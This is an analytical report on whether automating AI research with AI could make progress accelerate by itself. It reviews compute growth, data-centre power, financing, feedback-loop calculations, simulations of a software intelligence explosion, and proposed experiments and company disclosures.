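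The last row comes from Epoch AI, which lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run. Developers have disclosed little about training compute since 2024, so the recent rate is less certain than the interval suggests. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the largest site grows 3.3-fold, developers must make up the difference by using chips more efficiently, combining sites or training for longer, though they can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely.

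### Sites, power and memory

Large data centres are easier to observe than chip sales. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database that estimates each site's power, chips and construction dates from satellite images and permits. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, as the largest site tracked in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers. Colossus 2 was second at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene third at 824 MW. These figures count power that the sites can already draw, whereas announcements often give the planned final size. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

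According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power has doubled every ten. Together these rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites improves by about 40% a year. A limit on power therefore becomes less restrictive as companies replace old chips. It still delays new sites, because their chips can't run without a grid connection. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack used five sites with a combined 1.43 GW to avoid waiting for one developer to connect a very large site. Researchers could measure such delays directly by comparing the planned opening dates of many sites with later satellite images.

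Local opposition is another cause of delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the world is on course to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. The share of compute lost may be smaller than this, because a company can build elsewhere.

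Memory has become the most expensive part of AI chips, accounting for nearly two thirds of component costs in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A high share could mean that memory is scarce or that each chip contains more of it. Rental prices are better evidence of a general shortage. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, although the same performance normally gets cheaper over time.

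### Time horizons if compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute C. Efficiency follows the Jones equation, with experiment compute E as the only research input. In steady growth this gives:

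growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

Here λ/β is the return to research, and ε is the percentage increase in the horizon when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If C and E grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the horizon's growth rate. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

The estimate of ε is 0.454, so doubling training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. It comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. A single slope fitted both families fairly well across about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the gains seemed to level off at the highest levels of compute. The paper doesn't present the evidence from two families as decisive.

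From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every seven months. With ε at 0.454, that requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues attribute 3.5-fold of this to algorithms, so algorithms account for a little under half of horizon growth on a logarithmic scale. This share is a different quantity from ε, and it is very uncertain because the 95% interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Algorithms would not keep contributing this much if compute stopped growing, because in this model they improve steadily only when experiment compute grows.

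The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive two years later, or seven years later if the levelling off in the two model families is real.

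Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every seven months for two more years and every fourteen months after that. A milestone three doublings away arrives on time, one six doublings away is 18 months late, and one nine doublings away is more than three years late.

The model may understate how quickly horizons can grow without faster growth in compute. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, compute and horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Since 2023, the horizons METR measures have grown almost sevenfold a year, doubling every 131 days, while OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold. The comparison is imperfect because the compute total includes chips that serve customers. Even so, it suggests that something besides compute, such as reasoning models, has contributed more to horizon growth than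 it does in the model.

Leaving out research labour also affects the result. With human researchers included in the model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This version still left out AI researchers, whose number could grow much faster. The model therefore assumes there is no software-only acceleration, so its forecast can't be evidence against one. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted that limits on compute would slow horizon growth somewhat, but that substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed growth up again.

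### How long training takes

Whitfill and colleagues' equations also treat new compute as if it produced better models immediately. But a large model takes months to train, so if each generation has to help build the next, training time limits the number of generations per year.

Suppose a developer spends three months training each model and another three on work that can't overlap with training, such as choosing the design beforehand and testing the model afterwards. The developer produces two generations a year. If AI makes the other work ten times faster, that rises to about 3.6. Even if the other work took no time, the three-month training runs would limit the developer to four generations a year.

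A developer can raise this limit by training for less time on the same chips, but each model then gets less compute. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that a tenfold difference in training compute corresponds to a difference of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Length of run | Generations a year, other work takes 3 months | Generations a year, other work takes 9 days | Points lost compared with a 3-month run |
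|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 1 month | 3.0 | 9.2 | 7 |
| 1 week | 3.7 | 23 | 17 |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer that switches to one-month runs loses about six months of progress. This loss happens only once, since later one-month models don't fall further behind. Shorter runs bring little benefit while the other work is slow, but they more than double the number of generations once it is fast.

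Faster progress also gives developers a reason to shorten runs, because a long run commits them to methods that become outdated before it ends. Suppose a developer fixes its methods when a run starts and wants the best model by a given date. If efficiency grows at rate g in natural logarithms and the run lasts T years, effective compute at that date is proportional to

T × e^(−gT)

Suppose a training run must finish by a fixed date and keeps the chips and efficiency it starts with. Its effective compute is highest when its length in years is 1/g, where g is the combined continuous annual growth rate of chips and efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips and efficiency tripling each year (g = 1.10), the best length is about 11 months. If efficiency improved ten times as fast, it would be 33 days. Growth in chips also shortens the best run if waiting lets a developer start with more of them.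 With chips growing fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, the best length is nearly five months, within Epoch AI's estimate of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5. The length of past runs is therefore a poor guide to the length of runs during a rapid acceleration.

Some improvements don't need a new run. A developer can give an existing model further training or make it cheaper to run, which increases the supply of AI researchers straight away.

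Experiments also take a minimum amount of time. Twenty two-day experiments take 40 days if each depends on the result of the last, however quickly AI interprets them. Extra compute can shorten the sequence. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, the developer can run an experiment and both possible follow-ups at the same time, then discard the follow-up that doesn't match the result. The sequence then takes 20 days but needs 30 experiments instead of 20. If the stock of chips is fixed, the extra experiments leave less compute for other research.

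### How revenue buys more chips

So far, growth in chips has come from outside the model. In practice, better models earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pay for chips that help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition for acceleration. Besides the quantities already in the condition, it requires five elasticities:

- the response of output or revenue to capability;
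- the response of capability to training compute;
- the response of capability to data;
- the response of algorithmic improvements to experiment compute;
- the response of algorithmic improvements to research inference compute.

Output can mean the whole economy or the budget of one company. Let y be its response to capability, t and d the responses of capability to training compute and data, and e and k the responses of improvements to the two kinds of research compute. Let a be the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. Progress accelerates if

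software loop + y × (t + d) + y × a × (e + k)/β > 1

The software loop is the earlier three-term product, which was 0.525 in the example with β = 0.8 and a = 2. Suppose t is also 2, d is 0.5, and e and k add up to 0.4. If 1% more capability raises the budget by 0.1%, the total is 0.875 and progress slows. If it raises the budget by 0.2%, the total is 1.225 and progress accelerates. A software loop too weak to accelerate progress by itself can therefore still contribute to an acceleration when the stock of chips grows.

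The effect of capability on revenue is hard to isolate. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of this growth, and capability rose by 14 index points a year, each point brought about 8% more revenue. They also estimate that 1% more training compute raises capability by about 0.065 points. Together, these figures imply that 1% more training compute brings about 0.5% more revenue, half of what the loop through training compute would need to accelerate on its own. The true figure could be lower, since better marketing and wider adoption also raised revenue.

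It could also be higher, because companies' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for that plan, much of it arranged before revenue surged. By May 2026, annualized revenue exceeded $47 billion.

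About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

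Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. An article on AI financing in The Information, a technology news site, described capital, not compute, as the emerging main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that 1 GW of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI and The Information could both be right, because a leading developer with the support of Google and Broadcom can borrow on terms that smaller companies can't get. But even leading developers depend on a few suppliers being able to take on more risk.

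A shortage of chips can also limit the revenue meant to pay for more of them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand, so paying customers hit usage limits and outages. A company in this position has to choose between using its chips to serve customers, who bring in money for more chips, and using them for research.

### When spending meets the size of the economy

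One company can expand without changing chip prices much, but the whole industry can't. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected worldwide capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, almost 1% of world output. In June it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on borrowing or investors.

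Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require total spending to more than double each year, even with cheaper chips. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that "we run out of GDP". If spending starts at $1 trillion in 2027 and doubles every year, it reaches $16 trillion in 2031, roughly 15% of today's world output, and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half. If it instead grows 70% a year, as the largest cloud companies' spending has recently, it would still exceed $8 trillion in 2031.

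Spending could continue on that path only if AI made the economy grow much faster. There is little sign of this yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. They may underestimate future systems, but an increase of that size would pay for only a small part of the spending needed.

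## Combining the estimates in two worked calculations

Two papers use published estimates to check the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would become strong enough if AI kept improving at recent rates.

### How much each index point has to add

Cunningham and colleagues found estimates for the first term of their condition (the return to research) and the third (the response of capability to efficiency). They found almost no direct evidence for the second (the response of research effort to capability), so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product of the terms to exceed 1.

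1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1.
2. A model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 15 points for a tenfold increase. If better algorithms work just like more compute, the response of capability to efficiency is also 6.5.
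3. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, so each extra index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, each point added ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9%.

The product is 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration requires. To reach 1, uplift would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

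Each input has a weakness. The return of 1 combines a rate of algorithmic progress from models up to 2023 with more recent growth in staff and chips. The response of 6.5 comes from comparing models with different amounts of training compute. If developers with more compute also have better methods, or if new methods help mainly in larger training runs, 6.5 is too high and the true threshold is above 15%.

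The fourfold uplift is the least reliable input. It comes from Anthropic's survey about Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gain is from a different model, Opus 4.8. The survey also covered only people's output. Adjusting for this with Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour lowers the estimate from 9% per point to about 5%.

An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise in the gain per point. Anthropic's employees reported a twofold uplift with Claude Opus 4.6 and a fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview a month later. If Mythos Preview represented six months of progress, as Todd estimates, it was about 7 points better, and each point added about 10%. The gain per point would have exceeded the threshold only if the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. Cunningham and colleagues expect this gain to grow, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going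 from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

### Changing the inputs

The next table applies the same formula to other published estimates, with research effort still tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues calculated the result for threefold progress and fourfold uplift, and the rest are new calculations.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | Gain per point needed | Product if uplift is 4 | If uplift is 2.5 | If uplift is 2 |
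|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 23% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7% per point. A fourfold uplift meets it, but a twofold uplift, which adds only about 4% per point, still does not.

However, the inputs of the one combination that passes are inconsistent. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute fivefold, a response of 6.5 would raise the index by about 25 points a year, but it has risen by only 14 to 16. Threefold efficiency growth would imply about 18, which is much closer. Tenfold efficiency growth would produce 15 points a year only if training compute had stopped growing or the response were about 3.8. A response of 3.8 raises the threshold to about 12%, and the fourfold uplift fails again.

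The uplift is also inconsistent with the assumed threefold annual growth in research effort. If AI made research four times as productive in the 13 months between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the survey, total research effort grew about elevenfold a year. Tenfold algorithmic progress would then imply a return of about 1, not 2.1. A return of 1 could be too low because extra effort takes time to produce better algorithms, but a valid calculation must still use inputs from the same period.

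### A check from spending

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the second term without a survey. If companies spend efficiently, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to inference, multiplied by the value of a better model relative to more copies of the old one. An older study implies that one index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies.

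Inference would have to take at least half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold by this method. If inference took 10% of spending, each index point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. The 9% figure would require a share between 29% and 58%.

Without a published figure for this share, the comparison can't show which estimate is wrong. The survey may greatly overstate the gain, or inference may already take up a large part of research budgets. Companies may also be spending too little on inference, which is plausible when agents have improved faster than budgets could adjust. One published figure would rule out some of these explanations.

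The calculation also leaves out improvements that reduce the computing power needed to run models, which let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show that these improvements create a second loop, which could bring the total above 1 even if the first loop alone is below 1. They think the second loop is currently weak, because agents in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

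### Tadepalli's two returns

Tadepalli's calculation depends mainly on the cost of running models. It requires two returns to exceed 1, one for efficiency and one for capability:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research staff = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

capability return = (k × s × growth of time horizon) ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

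The growth rates are annual and in natural logarithms, so 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth in a year and 1.93 means nearly sevenfold growth. The tail index k converts longer time horizons into a smaller share of human-only work. The factor s is the share of horizon growth that comes from software, and it is included because the condition assumes no new chips. Tadepalli gets 3.45 using unrounded inputs.

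Capability passes easily. Efficiency passes by only 7%, so a small error in either growth rate could reverse the result.

To allow for such errors, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulated draws, each with a random value for every input. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
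| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and it depends on the model being correct. He says that it isn't the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. The data also describe past AI development, when companies kept adding chips.

The 49% was also almost certain to be close to half, because the central estimate of the efficiency return is 1.07, and slightly more than half of the draws will exceed 1 however wide the range is. Better data could therefore move the 49% a long way in either direction.

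Most of that movement would come from the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency progress combines with the other inputs. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both requirements, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

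### Recalculating the efficiency return

The weighted average of 0.92 gives half the weight to the estimate from the price of running models and a sixth to each of the three estimates from training. The table shows the return each estimate would give by itself. The last column uses Tadepalli's upper value for growth in research inputs, 1.15, which includes experiment compute as well as staff.

| Estimate of efficiency progress | Rate per year | Return, staff only | Return, with experiment compute |
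|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Price of running models | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| Pretraining of language models | 0.99 | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Training in computer vision | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Only the 1.07 is Tadepalli's published result. The 0.09 in the last row comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' finding that changes equally useful at every scale improved training efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years. With a return of 0.10, doubling all past research effort would improve efficiency by 7%. No plausible values for the other inputs could then produce an acceleration.

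The 0.09 is probably too low for this purpose because it describes training, whereas the model needs the cost of running AI, which has clearly fallen much faster. But the higher estimates may be too high, because developers can make AI cheaper to run by training a small system for longer, which takes more training compute. Measuring how fast running costs fall when training compute stays fixed would help settle this.

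### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is experiment compute. If it counts as a research input that grows at the rate in the last column, the efficiency return exceeds 1 in about 29% of draws, down from 56%. This adjustment only corrects the estimate of past returns and doesn't account for a shortage of experiments once the number of chips stops growing. In Whitfill and Wu's Cobb–Douglas case, with a fixed number of experiments and a weight of one third on labour, a return of 0.80 becomes 0.27. The reduction would be smaller if better algorithms also reduced the compute each experiment needs.

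Tadepalli mentions other limits. The staff figures cover the years since late 2022, but the price data run only from April 2024 to November 2025. The model also does not separately represent AI that chooses research directions better than any person. It treats this as more efficient work on a task that AI can already do.

Both calculations use a return to research close to 1, so they agree more than their results suggest. They differ in how much research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, effort now rises by at most about 0.56%, because people and chips still do much of the work. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually supplies most research labour, so effort rises by the full 1%. The loop could therefore be too weak now and still reach the threshold later.

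### How large and fast an acceleration could be

Neither calculation shows how much progress an acceleration would bring. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate that progress for a company whose AI can do all of its research. They assume that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that every system is as capable as that person and thinks 30 times as fast. They also assume that the stock of chips stays fixed.

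| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in the pace of progress per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In about 60% of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement at the normal rate.

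The initial speed-up can account for almost all of these one-year results. If the feedback had no effect and progress stayed at its new pace, a sixfold speed-up would bring three years of progress in one, and a twentyfold speed-up would bring ten. About 60% of draws from the range Davidson and Houlden chose are above 6 and 17% are above 20, nearly the same as the shares that reach three and ten years of progress in the full simulation. There, draws in which progress speeds up further roughly offset draws in which it slows down.

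Feedback matters more over shorter periods. In 41% of the simulations, three years of progress happen in four months. Without feedback, that would require an 18-fold initial speed-up, which only 21% of draws have.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. Five AI researchers gave estimates from 2 to 20 for the speed-up of AI progress as a whole, and their average corresponds to about 10 for software. Other methods gave between 5 and 28 for similar systems, and Forethought chose a median of 8 to be conservative. The simulations also assume that the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute is 1, which puts no ceiling on the gain from extra labour.

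The median return of 1.2 comes from several judgements. Davidson and Houlden started with 1.4 from computer vision and raised it to about 4, because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because people will already have made the easy improvements. Their correction for the scale of hardware removes a little under half of the return, whereas counting only gains that don't depend on scale removes about 90% in Tadepalli's model.

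They also assume that the return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about a sixth of the distance to those limits, or roughly two years' worth of progress. The total distance is largely a guess. The estimate starts from a calculation that people learn with about a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to train such an AI system, then adds possible improvements on human learning.

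Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changed the results, because the simulated company used some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. When AI took over research gradually, the share of simulations with ten years of progress in one year rose from about 18% to 32%. That version assumed a higher return and more distant limits because it started earlier.

### Why the forecasts differ

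The AI Futures Project expects a faster acceleration than Forethought, which sees a roughly 20% chance of progress accelerating faster than in the project's median *AI 2027* scenario. They differ most on the value of research taste, the ability to choose what to work on. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI matching the best human programmers would make software progress 5 times as fast, and AI matching the best researchers 417 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's scenario has far more researchers than today, but their research taste is no better.

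Naam, by contrast, argues that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger, which in Cunningham and colleagues' terms means a product between 0.1 and 0.2. Their formula gives 0.18 if uplift is 1.55, as Greenblatt estimates. It gives 0.10 if research effort also rises only as labour to the power of 0.55, the exponent he uses. An uplift much lower than Anthropic's survey found is therefore enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's, even with a return to research of 1.

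In an August 2025 pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, about rapid acceleration. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. For that to happen while training compute continued to grow fivefold a year, algorithms would have to improve about six times as fast as they do now. That is also the pace at which software alone would bring three years of progress in one.

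Forethought's 60% is much higher than these chances, but it assumes that AI can already do all AI research. Someone who accepted that 60% and saw a one-in-three chance of full automation by 2029 would also arrive at 20%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Combined with Forethought's 60%, that would imply about 36%. So most of the difference between 20% and 36% could come from when people expect full automation, rather than what they expect to happen after it.

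## Choosing the experiments and disclosures that would decide the question

Because staff and chips have increased together, past data can't show how fast research would go if only staff increased. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that analysts had already learned most of what they could from such data, and that experiments were the best way to find out more. An experimenter can change one input and hold the others fixed.

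### Randomised budgets for research teams

A company could randomly choose some research teams to get more people, more compute or both, while the others keep their normal budget. Ho and Whitfill suggested randomising compute, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested randomising labour as well. After a few months, the company would try each team's best method in a larger training run and measure the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Without the larger run, the trial would favour methods that work only in small models.

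If labour can replace experiments, teams with extra people should do much better even without extra compute. If compute is the bottleneck, extra people should add little until compute also rises. The table shows invented results for the average team, with normal output set at 100.

| | Normal compute | Double compute |
|---|---|---|
| Normal labour | 100 | 150 |
| Double labour | 120 | 200 |

Doubling labour multiplies output by 1.2, and doubling compute multiplies it by 1.5. In a Cobb–Douglas function, where σ is 1, doubling both would multiply output by 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. The gain in the table is 2, so σ is below 1. A joint gain of less than 1.8 would mean σ is above 1.

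The CES function turns these results into an estimate. Adding its equations for the two cells in which only one input doubles eliminates compute's weight and leaves:

1.2^ρ + 1.5^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

The equation always has the solution ρ = 0. Its only other solution is ρ = −1, which gives σ = 0.5. Compute's weight is two thirds, and adding labour alone could never raise output above 1.5 times its normal level.

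A small error would overturn this conclusion. If the teams with doubled labour had scored 133 instead of 120, the separate gains would multiply to 2, σ would be 1 and there would be no ceiling.

Real teams would probably vary by much more than that. Suppose a typical team's output differs from the average by a factor of about 1.6 (a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms). With ten teams in each cell, the 95% interval would include every value of σ from zero to infinity. The company would need about 700 teams in each cell, or 2,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1.

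Changing budgets by a larger factor helps far more than adding teams. With tenfold increases, the same σ would give outputs of 143 for extra labour, 250 for extra compute and 1,000 for both. Eight teams in each cell would then be enough, but half of the 32 teams would need ten times their normal staff. If a normal team has five people, the trial would need 880 researchers. A cheaper version would keep every team at its normal size and cut some teams to a tenth of their usual compute. This gives the same ratio of labour to compute as a tenfold increase in staff, though a small team with few chips may not behave like a large team with a normal number.

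Even a precise result could mislead. Teams may need longer than the trial to reorganise around plentiful labour, in which case the trial would underestimate σ. Ideas also spread between teams, so a team with little compute could benefit from experiments run by a team with more, which would make compute look less important than it is.

### AI agents in place of people

Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the cost of the same experiment by using AI labour. An experimenter can give one group of agents ten or a hundred times as much research inference compute as another, while no company could vary staffing that much between groups.

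In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up most of the cost. If a normal run costs $200 for inference and $800 for experiments, eight runs in each cell of a tenfold trial would cost about $180,000 in total, which an outside organisation could afford.

If a software-only acceleration is possible, agents with more time to think should get more out of the same experiments, for example by planning them better. If compute is the bottleneck, their progress should level off until they get more compute for experiments.

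Agents may also level off because they have found every improvement they are capable of finding, as in the apple-picking model, and the formula would then give a misleading σ. Suppose output rises from 100 to 105 with ten times the labour, to 105 with ten times the compute and to 107 with both. The separate gains multiply to 1.10, which is more than the joint gain of 1.07, so the formula would put σ above 1 even though neither input helps much. The trial can measure substitution only if output rises substantially when both inputs increase.

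The choice of problem matters too, because labour will seem to replace experiments more easily when a test run takes two minutes and little compute than when the research needs large training runs.

### Asking managers

The easiest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The survey would take each manager a few minutes, and the same formula would apply to the answers.

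The third question is essential because the estimate of σ depends on its answer. The guesses quoted earlier for Anthropic were a 1.5-fold gain from twice the researchers and a 1.18-fold gain from twice the chips. Given these guesses, σ is about 0.46 if doubling both would double output, but 1 if doubling both would raise output only 1.77-fold.

Most managers can't answer this precisely, because they have never seen their compute double while their staff stayed the same. Rounding 1.33 down to 1.2 is enough to suggest a ceiling that doesn't exist. Managers competing for chips also have a reason to exaggerate what more chips would achieve. Their answers are therefore more useful for choosing which trials to run than for estimating σ. Asking about a tenfold increase would widen the differences between answers, but managers would have even less experience to rely on.

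### Efficiency at several scales

Another experiment would test whether new methods help as much in small training runs as in large ones. Researchers would train models with methods from different years, using compute budgets that span several orders of magnitude, and calculate how much compute each newer method saves at each budget.

The compute saved by better algorithms should be similar at every training budget if progress can continue on fixed chips, but should grow with the budget if progress depends on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues as finding efficiency gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. If research effort triples each year, these rates imply returns to research of 0.37 and 0.83.

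The largest runs would account for almost all of the cost. At the approximate price given earlier for OpenAI's research compute, $30 million for 1.3 × 10^25 operations, a run of 10^22 operations would cost about $23,000, one of 10^24 about $2.3 million, and one as large as Grok 4's about $1.2 billion. Outsiders could therefore afford much of the range, but only a few companies could test the frontier, as Ho and Whitfill acknowledge. Data-swap tests have the same limitation.

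Training gains may have grown with scale only because researchers expected compute budgets to grow. A company could test this by randomly assigning some teams to improve training at a fixed budget and others to prepare for the next, larger run. If both groups found equally large gains, the past dependence of gains on scale would be a poor guide to progress with a fixed number of chips.

### Comparing one model with the next

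None of these experiments measures how much research effort rises when models improve, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence for this term. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if switching to the newer model had raised research productivity by 15%.

A company could give some teams the newer model and others the older one, but the models would need to differ by more than one point. If teams vary as much as in the earlier example, distinguishing the threshold gain of 15% from the estimated 9% would take nearly 900 teams in each group. With models five points apart, the threshold gain is 2.2-fold and the estimated gain is 1.5-fold, so about 35 teams in each group would be enough.

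The main drawback is that half the teams would have to use an outdated model for months. Some would probably resist, as developers did in METR's second trial. The company would also have to measure completed research, not just coding speed.

### What companies could publish

Companies already hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues consider three unknowns most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside companies, how they divide research spending, and how much AI directly contributes to research.

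| Disclosure | What outsiders could calculate | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of research spending on staff, experiments and research inference | The weight of each input in research effort | Estimates for staff and for compute as a whole |
| Growth of each input | Growth of research effort | Estimates of total staff and compute, and one OpenAI figure on inference |
| Efficiency gains, with the training compute of each model | The return to research | Outside estimates, with little on training compute since 2024 |
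| Origin of technical advances | How much AI contributes by itself | Isolated statements by companies |

The OpenAI figure is the 100-fold rise over six months in the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have gone from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.2% to 20%. If compute makes up two thirds of research spending, Cunningham and colleagues' spending method implies that each extra index point adds between 0.1% and 0.2% to research effort in the first case and between 2% and 4% in the second. Both ranges are well below the 15% threshold.

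Heavier use also doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.6 system card that no model in that family reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold when it helps roughly as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

Later figures from OpenAI are more informative. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile user more than $7,000, at the prices customers pay. If both figures describe the same group of people, average use was at least $940 a day, or about $235,000 over 250 working days. Outsiders could work out what share of research spending this represents if OpenAI also published the average, the number of researchers and what the inference costs the company.

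Information on where advances come from is even less complete. In a post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6, OpenAI credited the GPT-5.6 Sol model with landing several of the improvements autonomously. Without the total number of improvements and the size of each, readers can't tell whether that contribution was large or trivial. A company could record, for every advance it adopts, who proposed and tested it, how much compute it took to find, and how much compute it saved. Toner and colleagues suggest counting the improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author, and comparing the compute spent on experiments designed mainly by AI with the compute spent on those designed mainly by people.

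### Metrics for regular reporting

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies, governments and independent organisations could track over time. Four of them are directly relevant to the inputs and outputs of research. The table gives the paper's ratings.

| Metric | Ease of collection | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute among uses | Moderate to high | High |
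| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
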